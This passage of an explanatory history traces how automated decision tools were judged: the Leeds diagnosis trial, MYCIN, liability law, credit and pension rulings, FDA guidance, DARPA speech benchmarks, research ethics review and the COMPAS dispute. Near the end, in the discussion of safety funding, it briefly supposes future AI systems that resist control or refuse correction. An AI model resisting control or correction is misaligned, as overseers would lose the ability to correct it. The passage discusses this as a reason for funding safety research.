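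Choosing what to rate also involved values. The rating for stopping effectiveness assumed an armed opponent who might return fire. No rating addressed the concern of a Denver resident who mainly worried about police shooting unarmed people. Experts and officials can divide the work once they agree on what to measure, but much of an ethical dispute may be about what to measure. The case also differs from those involving applicants or patients, because bullets have no claim to fair treatment.

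### Bayes's theorem at the bedside in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal, of the surgery department at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program that helped diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The calculation starts from base rates. In the Leeds trial, 85 patients turned out to have appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, mostly pain for which doctors found no cause. If those were the only two possibilities, a new patient would have an 85 in 234 chance of appendicitis, about 36 percent.

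Suppose a symptom occurs in 70 percent of 85 patients with appendicitis and in 20 percent of 149 patients without it. That would be 59.5 patients with appendicitis and 29.8 without, so a patient with the symptom has a 59.5 in 89.3 chance of appendicitis, about 67 percent. If the patient also has a second symptom, with frequencies of 60 and 30 percent, the chance rises to 80 percent, assuming the two symptoms occur independently of each other among patients with the same condition.

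The trial ran for 11 months in 1971 and covered 304 emergency patients. The researchers entered into the program the findings that a registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, made on first seeing each patient. They kept the program's answer from the medical team so it could not influence treatment. They then compared it with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 242, or 79.6 percent. The doctors wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, while the program made this error in 6.

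De Dombal's group tested its own program in its own hospital, and the program relied on doctors' observations. In two cases the doctors could not agree on the findings, so there was nothing to enter, and the researchers counted both cases as failures of the program.

A much larger trial followed in eight centres with 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, 1986) reported that the program was correct in only 68 percent of the cases in which doctors used it and the researchers knew the outcome. The doctors were less experienced than the Leeds registrars. Even so, the accuracy of the first doctor to see a patient rose from 45.6 percent before the computers arrived to 65.3 percent afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92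 percent of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the researchers identified one, the structured form doctors used to record symptoms. Doctors who received only the form improved from 45.7 to 56.7 percent, while those who also had a computer reached 64.8 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form, which prompted doctors to record the relevant facts. This fits Dawes's view that much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for.

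The ethical question in Leeds was who made the diagnosis. De Dombal's group compared the program to a stethoscope, which helps doctors to hear but leaves them free to disregard what they hear. The comparison puts responsibility on the doctor, but it is imperfect because a stethoscope transmits a sound that the doctor has to interpret, while the program supplies an interpretation that a tired doctor can adopt. Adams and colleagues considered the danger that doctors would "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their ability to make decisions, but saw no sign of it. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after the trial, 4 disapproved of the system on principle.

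### MYCIN and the defence that "it only advises"

Most expert systems ran on hand-written rules, so nobody could dismiss them as mere statistics. The best-known medical example is MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University to recommend antibiotics. One of its rules, in simplified form, was that if a bacterium does not hold a certain stain, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. Specialists estimated the strength of the evidence for each rule as a number. The program worked backwards from the question of treatment through the relevant rules, and prompted the doctor to enter any missing facts.

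*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of how good the program's advice was. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight experts from other institutions judged all of them without knowing who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program.

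They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. In all ten cases, MYCIN also chose a treatment that would have worked against the actual cause. Its lead over the best specialist was small, with the experts accepting MYCIN's advice in 52 of 80 judgements and the specialist's in 50, and ten cases are too few to rank good prescribers reliably. But the trial does show that outside experts rated MYCIN's advice about as highly as the specialists' when they could not tell which advice came from the program. An earlier study was not blinded, so the researchers could not rule out bias for or against the computer.

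Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN could be valuable to doctors with little experience of such infections, but listed cost and "legal implications" among the questions that "remain to be answered". The program's opening message, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, described it as "designed to advise" users. MYCIN could also explain a recommendation when a doctor asked. Builders of expert systems saw this as an advantage over statistical programs, which could offer little explanation beyond their arithmetic.

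"It only advises" is a different defence from "it's only statistics". It describes a system's role rather than how it works, so it applies equally to a rulebook, a formula or an LLM. People who use it also accept that somebody must answer for the decision, and the dispute in the 1980s was over who that would be.

Steven Frank explained negligence law to developers in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* (1988). A negligence claim depends on whether a person failed to act with reasonable care and whether that failure caused the injury. Frank reasoned that a doctor who blamed a diagnostic program for bad treatment would be admitting to letting the program act as the doctor, so the patient's claim would fall on the doctor. If the doctor then sued the developer, an incorrect diagnosis alone would not prove the program defective, since even human diagnoses are legally required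 only to be reasonable. A developer who had tested the program carefully and warned of its limits would be hard to sue successfully.

On this reasoning, the defence protects the developer well, but only while a person really makes the decision. Frank expected liability to grow as computers moved from assisting people to acting independently. He thought programs controlling factory production would face it sooner, because no human judgement came between the output and the product. This was a forecast, because no court had yet decided whether software counted as a product or a service for such claims. Decades later, the SCHUFA case in Europe raised the question of whether a credit score that lenders rely on heavily is already a decision.

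Other writers of the time also assumed that someone would be responsible for these systems. *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems* (1988) recommended the methods of safety engineering, in which developers and users look for hazards beforehand and remove or control them. According to *Expert Systems*, an article on corporate uses, many proponents might be overlooking the legal risks to the engineers who built a system, the specialists who supplied its knowledge and the people who used it. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned that doctors might also be liable for failing to use a computer system that was accessible and reduced danger to patients.

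In 1961 Carlos Vallbona, a doctor in Houston, wrote about the moral implications of automation in medicine, and he returned to the subject a few years later in *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine*. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked when it was appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it, and what legal status its advice had. Much of this discussion came before such programs were in regular use. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, were actively being used to advise doctors.

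### Credit scores, pensions and the limits of accuracy

Lenders and pension plans already used statistical methods routinely, which raised the legal question in the United States of what the methods' accuracy could justify. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. It allows scoring systems to consider age if they are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound".

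Regulation B, which implements the act, defines the phrase. The lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The system's purpose must be to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. Its developers must build and validate it using accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

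A lender whose system meets these conditions may use age as a predictor, though it may not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. A loan officer who relies on personal judgement may consider age only where it bears on something specific, such as whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan. This is the closest the law of the period came to the oversight claim, because it let lenders use age more freely in a system that had passed technical evaluation than in human judgement.

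Congress kept the permission narrow. Lenders still could not use race, religion or sex as inputs, even where these might have improved a prediction. However accurate its scoring system, a lender also had to give rejected applicants specific reasons if they asked, and under Regulation B it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The bank in the earlier example would have to name the factors that lowered the score, perhaps the size of the applicant's existing debts.

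The Supreme Court went further in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department ran a pension plan that paid retired men and women equal monthly benefits. Because women live longer on average, a woman's pension cost more in total, and the department required women to contribute 14.84 percent more from their wages than men in the same job at the same pay.

Nobody in the case seriously disputed the averages. The Court still held that the charge violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. Many women die sooner than the average man, and they would have paid more throughout their working lives without receiving the extra years of benefits. The department argued that it was distinguishing by life expectancy, not sex, but sex was the only predictor of life expectancy it had used. The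 Court also observed that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, and the act would not allow an employer to charge employees more on that basis either.

If everyone contributes the same amount, men on average pay for part of women's pensions. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented, objected that this favoured women at men's expense. The majority answered that insurance always makes lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk people, as the healthy subsidise the sick. Statistics on the size of these subsidies can't determine which ones are fair.

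The ruling covered employers and did not govern how private insurers set their prices, and the Court refused to order refunds of past contributions. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court applied the same principle to an employer's plan in which men and women contributed equal amounts but women received smaller monthly pensions.

*Manhart* shows that a statistical system needs more than technical evaluation. The mortality tables would have passed any test of accuracy, but the department's use of them was illegal. The same kind of dispute returned decades later over scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

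### Software that a doctor can check

Medical software eventually received its own version of "it only advises", written into law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain programs that support clinical decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it interprets the four conditions that a program must meet:

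1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

None of the conditions depends on whether the program uses statistics or rules. The fourth requires the maker to support the old defence. The FDA recommends telling doctors in plain language what general method a program uses, what data its makers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing them relevant facts about the patient, including which information is missing.

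The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The agency expects both errors to become more likely under time pressure, so it still classes software for urgent decisions as a device. It does not intend to enforce its device rules for a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is one of its own examples. MYCIN was much like this program, but its trial concerned acute meningitis, which doctors must often treat before they know the cause, and a program for that purpose would probably count as a device today. The Leeds program, which helped doctors decide on emergency operations, probably would too.

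People disagree about how strictly to read the law. Some critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including a senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions that are not in the act and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revision on January 6, 2026 and replaced it later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner presented the January 6 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also report that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

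The fourth condition also assumes that a professional who reviews a recommendation will improve the decision, and the older research gives mixed support for this. Dawes and colleagues describe a few studies in which people who saw a formula's answer and could depart from it did worse than the formula alone. In one study, participants learned that a simple rule about team standings picked the winner of a baseball award 70 percent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball made more mistakes than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less often. But in the later trial of the Leeds program, doctors with a computer diagnosed better than doctors without one. If a doctor can check the advice, an injured patient has someone to hold responsible, but the patient may still be worse off if the doctor overrules a program that was right.

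## How research funding came to depend on measured performance, 1966 to 2026

After expensive disappointments in machine translation and speech recognition, the agencies that paid for AI research came to use measurement to decide which research to fund, whereas doctors and lenders used it to decide whether to rely on finished programs. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked both fields.

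### Pierce's two attacks

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce. Federal agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

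The committee supported this with measurements. People who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. One program printed both "onion" and "bow" for a word in a list of seeds because it could not determine the correct meaning. Editing helped, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The committee also reprinted sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, which read better than anything the newer systems produced because the demonstrators had used simple or selected text.

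ALPAC recommended supporting linguistics as a science, whatever its practical use, and developing better ways to evaluate translations. Hutchins (1996) considers the report's appendix on evaluation as influential as the report itself. In his obituary of Fred Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Liberman (2010) credits the committee with persuading the government to stop funding machine translation. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years.

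Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, which Liberman quotes at length. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," Pierce wrote. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

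Pierce also thought the goal was out of reach, because a machine that could type out general speech would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher whom ALPAC quotes, expected adequate machine translation only once machines could "understand" the text. Both men inferred a limit on what machines could do from their lack of understanding. This argument is close to the capability claim, and it helped take money away from people who were building AI, but it did not address how anyone should oversee the results.

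In 1971 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military agency that paid for most American AI research, committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding. According to the National Research Council, DARPA did so against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. Liberman's account is therefore too sweeping for the early 1970s when he says that Pierce's letter had an even more devastating effect than the ALPAC report, and that most American researchers outside IBM retreated to very limited problems or left the field.

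The best system, HARPY from Carnegie Mellon University, may have exceeded the programme's targets. But nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand, and people at DARPA and in the field disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended the programme without the planned second phase. J. C. R. Licklider, who had earlier run the responsible office, blamed the lack of an obviously good device to demonstrate, so the dispute over testing was probably only one reason it ended.

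### How DARPA scored speech recognition

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on evaluation methods in advance. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986, had research groups compete on the same task, with shared data and automatic scoring. Liberman believes that DARPA mainly wanted to persuade sceptics that it would not be paying for glamour and deceit.

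Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes the tests of June 1988. Speakers read out requests about naval ships. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives examples, including "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The procedure had six steps:

1. Texas Instruments recorded people reading from a set of 2,800 sentences, which used 991 different words between them.
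2. The National Bureau of Standards chose 300 recordings that no earlier test had used, 25 from each of 12 speakers. Organisers held back other recordings for future tests.
3. Researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers for systems that were supposed to recognise anyone's voice. A system could not do well merely because its builders had fitted it to the test speakers.
4. Each group ran its system on the same recordings under two conditions, with and without a fixed grammar that restricted which word could follow which. Everything else had to stay the same.
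5. The groups put their output into standard spellings, so that "SAN DIEGO" in one system and "SAN-DIEGO" in another would count as the same answer.
6. A scoring program lined up each output with the correct sentence and counted the wrong words, missing words and extra words. The total, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence, was the error rate.

With the date written as "May third", the Galveston request has eight words. These invented outputs show how the scoring works:

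| Output | Errors | Error rate | Would the user get the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ships were in Galveston May the third | 1 extra word | 12.5% | Yes |
| How many ships were in Galveston May first | 1 wrong word | 12.5% | No |
| Many chips were in Galveston May the third | 1 missing, 1 wrong, 1 extra | 37.5% | No |

The first two outputs get the same score, although one is harmless and the other would give a naval officer the count for the wrong day.

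Pallett acknowledged other weaknesses in the procedure. The organisers took consecutive recordings from a session instead of a random selection, and speakers tended to read carefully at the start and more casually towards the end. The scoring program also miscounted when a system did badly, though the distortion was slight for accurate systems. In one simulation, a system missed 26.9 percent of the words but the program reported only 0.16 percent as missing, because it paired missing words with extra ones and counted them as wrong words.

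The organisers had also dropped the live tests of 1987, in which people spoke directly to the machines, because running them took considerable effort. This lost little information about errors, since accuracy in the live tests had been close to accuracy on recordings. But the live tests had shown that the machines took about ten times as long to respond as the speaker had taken to talk, a delay that an error rate does not measure.

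### Why statistical methods did well

A statistical speech recogniser combines an estimate of how well a word fits the sound with an estimate of how likely the word is at that point in the sentence. Suppose a noisy recording fits "chips" a little better than "ships", with values of 0.4 and 0.3. In naval requests, the probability of "ships" after "how many" might be 0.05, and the probability of "chips" 0.0001. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.015 for "ships" and 0.00004 for "chips", so the program writes "ships" without needing grammar rules or information about what a ship is.

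The program makes its estimates from counts in recorded and transcribed speech, which DARPA's shared training data supplied. Every small improvement in the estimates also improved the score, while a deeper analysis of English did so only if it reduced the errors. The testing method itself came partly from researchers who used the statistical approach. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had long compared algorithms on fixed data with automatic scores, and Liberman traces some of DARPA's efforts to Jelinek's attempts to share the cost of expensive data with other laboratories.

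DARPA's tests spread a method that was already ahead of its competitors. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker built DRAGON, a purely statistical speech recogniser, at Carnegie Mellon. It soon outperformed competing systems, and HARPY was its successor. One history quoted by the National Research Council describes DRAGON as having no grammar, no expert rules and no intelligence: "Nothing but numbers." Bob Moore, a language researcher, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that in 1984 he was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful. He came to appreciate it from about 1989, after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA meetings and linguistics conferences.

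In 1997 the Bakers' company sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that let people speak without pausing between words. Pierce had been right that the field needed proper experiments. But the program could take dictation with nothing like a native speaker's intelligence, so in the case Pierce chose, he was wrong to infer that a machine without understanding would lack the ability.

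### From "patient money" to "show me the metrics"

Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but the tests also benefited them. Newcomers could join because the task and data were ready-made, and steadily improving scores helped DARPA justify funding for decades, even before there was a very successful product. DARPA extended the method to machine translation, text retrieval and summarisation.

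In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language researchers, senior academics recalled that before benchmarks, DARPA gave a few American institutions "patient money", with no statement of work and no required results. By contrast, one participant summed up the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics". These are the memories of people who had done well under the old system, which depended on knowing the right people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's money and authority with doing much to make scored tests the norm and to encourage the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning.

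By the 2010s the practice no longer depended on DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how an annual image-classification contest held from 2010 to 2017 became a showcase for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking set AI on a course towards ever-larger deep-learning models, which brought great achievements but left the field with long-standing problems of explainability, ethical harm and energy use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature, explains their reasoning. Larger networks and datasets reliably raise scores, so researchers who need a record score to publish in the best venues do best by enlarging a proven method. Several rival methods faded after about 2014, but this may simply be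 because deep learning worked better. Scores alone can't distinguish that explanation from the effect of publishing incentives.

An error rate does not show whether the people in the data agreed to its use, how much the workers who labelled it earned, or who suffers from the remaining errors. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should value ideas over leaderboard gains, and notes that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported improvement. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) write that people often assemble benchmark datasets by arbitrary processes that miss much of the task, as DARPA's organisers did when they took the next 25 sentences on the tape.

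DARPA wanted to know which speech recogniser made the fewest mistakes, and an error rate was a sensible way to measure that. Using it did not amount to arguing that ethics is unnecessary. However, the funding system DARPA built provided for technical evaluation but not ethical scrutiny, so a researcher could spend a whole career in it without anyone raising an ethical question. The result resembles what a supporter of the oversight claim would recommend, although nobody had to believe the claim to bring it about.

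### Did researchers stop calling their work AI?

According to a popular story, AI researchers reacted to funding cuts in the late 1980s by renaming their work "machine learning" or "data mining", which sounded more modest. If so, the claim that AI is "only statistics" began partly as a way for researchers to protect their grants.

The budget figures don't fit the story well. The National Research Council puts federal funding for AI research at $106 million in 1984 and $274 million in 1988, including DARPA's large Strategic Computing Program. Without that programme, the total fell only from $165 million to $159 million in 1988. There was a clearer fall later, when DARPA's basic-research budget for information sciences, which included AI, dropped from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Companies did suffer in the late 1980s, as the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

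The name "machine learning" was also in use while AI was still booming, since researchers held the first International Workshop on Machine Learning in 1981. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that their early papers used the logic-based methods typical of AI at the time and read like work from a different field. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* places the change in the late 1980s, "when pattern recognition became machine learning". On that account, people who already worked with statistics adopted an existing name, rather than AI researchers hiding under a new one. "Data mining" is more closely connected with AI, since its first workshop took place in 1989 at AI's main international conference.

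John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. The National Research Council found that some users of expert systems had switched to the term "knowledge-based systems" because "expert" promised too much. These reports make it likely that embarrassment influenced what people called their work, but they don't show how many researchers changed the name, or that they did it to keep their funding. In the 2010s, companies adopted the AI label for much of what they had previously called big data.

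### Why ethics committees seldom saw the data

University research in the United States already had a system of ethical review. The federal rules known since 1991 as the Common Rule require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to approve federally funded research on human subjects. A person is a human subject if a researcher interacts with them to obtain data or uses private information that identifies them. The rules exempt much research on existing data if the data are public or the researcher records them without identifying anyone.

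Suppose a team collects photographs from a public website and trains a program to judge from a face whether a job applicant is honest. The people in the photographs would probably not count as human subjects or, if they did, the exemption would probably cover the work. The applicants whom employers might later reject took no part in the research. Even if the committee reviewed the project, the Common Rule requires it not to count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks.

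Much machine learning research could therefore go from dataset to publication with only technical evaluation. The exemption that allowed this dates from federal rules of 1981 and depends on how a researcher obtains and records the data, so it applies equally to a historian who reads public court records. It did not come from a belief among lawmakers that statistics was harmless. The rules grew out of scandals in medical research, where the people at risk were usually the ones in the experiment. Most of the people put at risk by a trained model, however, may never have met the researcher.

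### Ethics as a condition of money and publication

In 2020, Stanford University tried to close this gap through grants, which DARPA had also used to influence research. Researchers who applied to its AI institute for funding had to submit a statement describing the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how they would reduce them. After the usual review of scientific merit, a panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes. The institute released the money only after the researchers had completed this process.

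Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported on its first year and 41 proposals in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel most often raised harm to minorities, the involvement of affected people, misuse, and whom the datasets represented. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Only about two dozen people answered, so the true share could plausibly be between 37 and 77 percent. They were also judging a scheme run by colleagues at their own university. Many respondents changed their plans, or thought they had, but the survey could not show whether anyone avoided harm as a result.

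NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, intervened at publication instead. In 2020 it required papers to include a statement on the work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and consequences for society. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that this did not apply. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about negative effects on society. A requirement at this stage reaches far more researchers than one university's grants, but it comes after they have collected the data and trained the model, so it can change how they describe the work much more easily than what they do.

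Money for teaching ethics increased in the same period. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) reports that four foundations and philanthropic groups awarded $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to bring ethics into undergraduate computing courses. Green doubts that such efforts are enough, because companies can use the language of ethics to deflect regulation without changing their behaviour. This criticism applies less to Stanford's scheme, which could withhold money.

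### Did the claim hold back money for safety research?

Funding for AI safety research, including research on the risk of catastrophe from future systems, was small and mostly private at first. The table lists only some of the larger announcements, and some of the amounts are budgets that the funder had yet to spend.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, mainly with money from Elon Musk | about $7 million | 37 research projects |
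| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation | about $5.6 million | A centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | First awards for research on safe "learning-enabled systems" |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | about $40 million | A call for technical safety research |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million | The Alignment Project, on keeping AI systems under control |
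| 2026 | The same project, with new partners including OpenAI | £27 million | Enlarged fund |

OpenAI's backers pledged more than $1 billion when it was founded in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. It used the money to build more capable systems as well as to study safety. Green describes the founding as an effort to reduce the "existential threat" from AI, and reports the pledged sum as donations.

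The claim plausibly slowed this funding, since an official who thinks of AI as a kind of regression has little reason to pay for research on systems that might resist control. But nobody appears to have published direct evidence, such as a grant decision or a memoir in which a funder gave that reason. IBM's internal report of about 1960 doesn't provide any, because it concerned support for AI research in general.

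The small sums have other possible explanations. In 2015 few funders thought AI would soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and few researchers were proposing to work on the problem, although most researchers surveyed in later years wanted it to have higher priority. Safety research also fit poorly with the established way of funding AI. A speech recognition group could promise DARPA fewer wrong words by the next year, but there was no agreed measure of whether a future system would accept correction. Paying for measurable progress may have held back safety research more than the belief that AI is merely statistics did, though this too is conjecture.

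The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is evidence that the method claim need not discourage funding for safety research. The programme's name describes the technology as systems that learn from data. The foundation offered money for research on their safety because engineers cannot easily guarantee how such systems will behave in conditions the data did not cover.

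## Whether a mathematical score can be biased, 2016 to 2021

NeurIPS's demand for impact statements annoyed Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington. After the 2020 conference, he wrote *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), an opinion article in The Spectator that described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias". This is about the plainest public form of the oversight claim, since it implies that nobody needs to examine a formula for prejudice.

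### The argument from y = ax + b

Domingos reasoned that a machine-learning algorithm is a complicated formula that contains no information about race, sex or class as such, so it can't be racist or sexist any more than y = ax + b can. He thought algorithms made better decisions than people, who have prejudices, and decades of research like Dawes's supported that view. He concluded that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of some group, which makes the algorithm worse at its job. A lender that adjusts its scores to accept as many women as men may turn away better-qualified applicants. A parole board that wants equal proportions of Black and white prisoners released may free more dangerous people.

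Domingos conceded more in the article than its slogan suggests. He accepted that both data and data scientists can be biased. He complained that critics had taken his objections to mean that no ethical considerations were valid. He also wanted legislators to make sure that nobody tampers with algorithms, which would itself be a kind of legal scrutiny.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thought Domingos's argument was incomplete. He wrote in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* that nobody needs to claim the expression ax + b is biased, because if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose a parole score is 2x + 1, where x is the number of earlier arrests. Two people have each committed three burglaries, but the police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily and have arrested that person three times and the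 other once. Their scores are 7 and 3. The arithmetic is correct, but the scores differ only because of the policing.

The comparison with y = ax + b also leaves out the choices that go into a score, such as the values of a and b and what x and y stand for. Commenters on Gelman's post distinguished the training procedure, which is neutral between groups, from the model it produces. One of them cited a University of Texas system for evaluating doctoral applicants, which sorted their previous universities into "elite", "good" and "other" after a survey of the computer science faculty. These categories record the professors' opinions, even when they are coded as numbers and look like data.

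Gelman did agree with Domingos that correcting a score is harder than it sounds. An analyst who knew the error in x could subtract it, but usually nobody knows it, and a clumsy correction can make the score worse. That is a good reason to make corrections carefully, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected score was right.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over a biased score had begun four years earlier. It concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the American company Northpointe, later renamed equivant. Its main score predicts whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. Some courts use it in sentencing, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

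*Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, reported that the company drew its scores from 137 questions and kept the exact calculation secret. The company, equivant, later disputed the number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

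ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the 2016 investigation. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and searched public records for new arrests in the following two years. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants.

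| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

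ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion. The company relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. If the labels had exaggerated the danger from Black defendants, a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants with that label would have been arrested again, but the share was slightly larger.

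Differences in criminal records explain part of the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

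ProPublica's reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more important error in the two-year samples, which contained too many people with a new arrest. This inflates the base rates and the precision in the table, but it affects the two error rates much less, because one is calculated only from people with a new arrest and the other only from people without one.

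The company's defence was also stronger for race than for sex. Among defendants with a high score, 61.2 percent of the men were arrested again within two years but only 47.5 percent of the women, so the same label overstated the women's risk relative to the men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. A single test for everyone seems to have been less accurate here than separate tests would have been, although Domingos expected adjustments for a group to make a score less accurate.

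### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about bias. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and half of group A and 30 percent of group B will reoffend. A score misses 30 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so it treats the groups alike on these two measures.

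1. In group A, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them.
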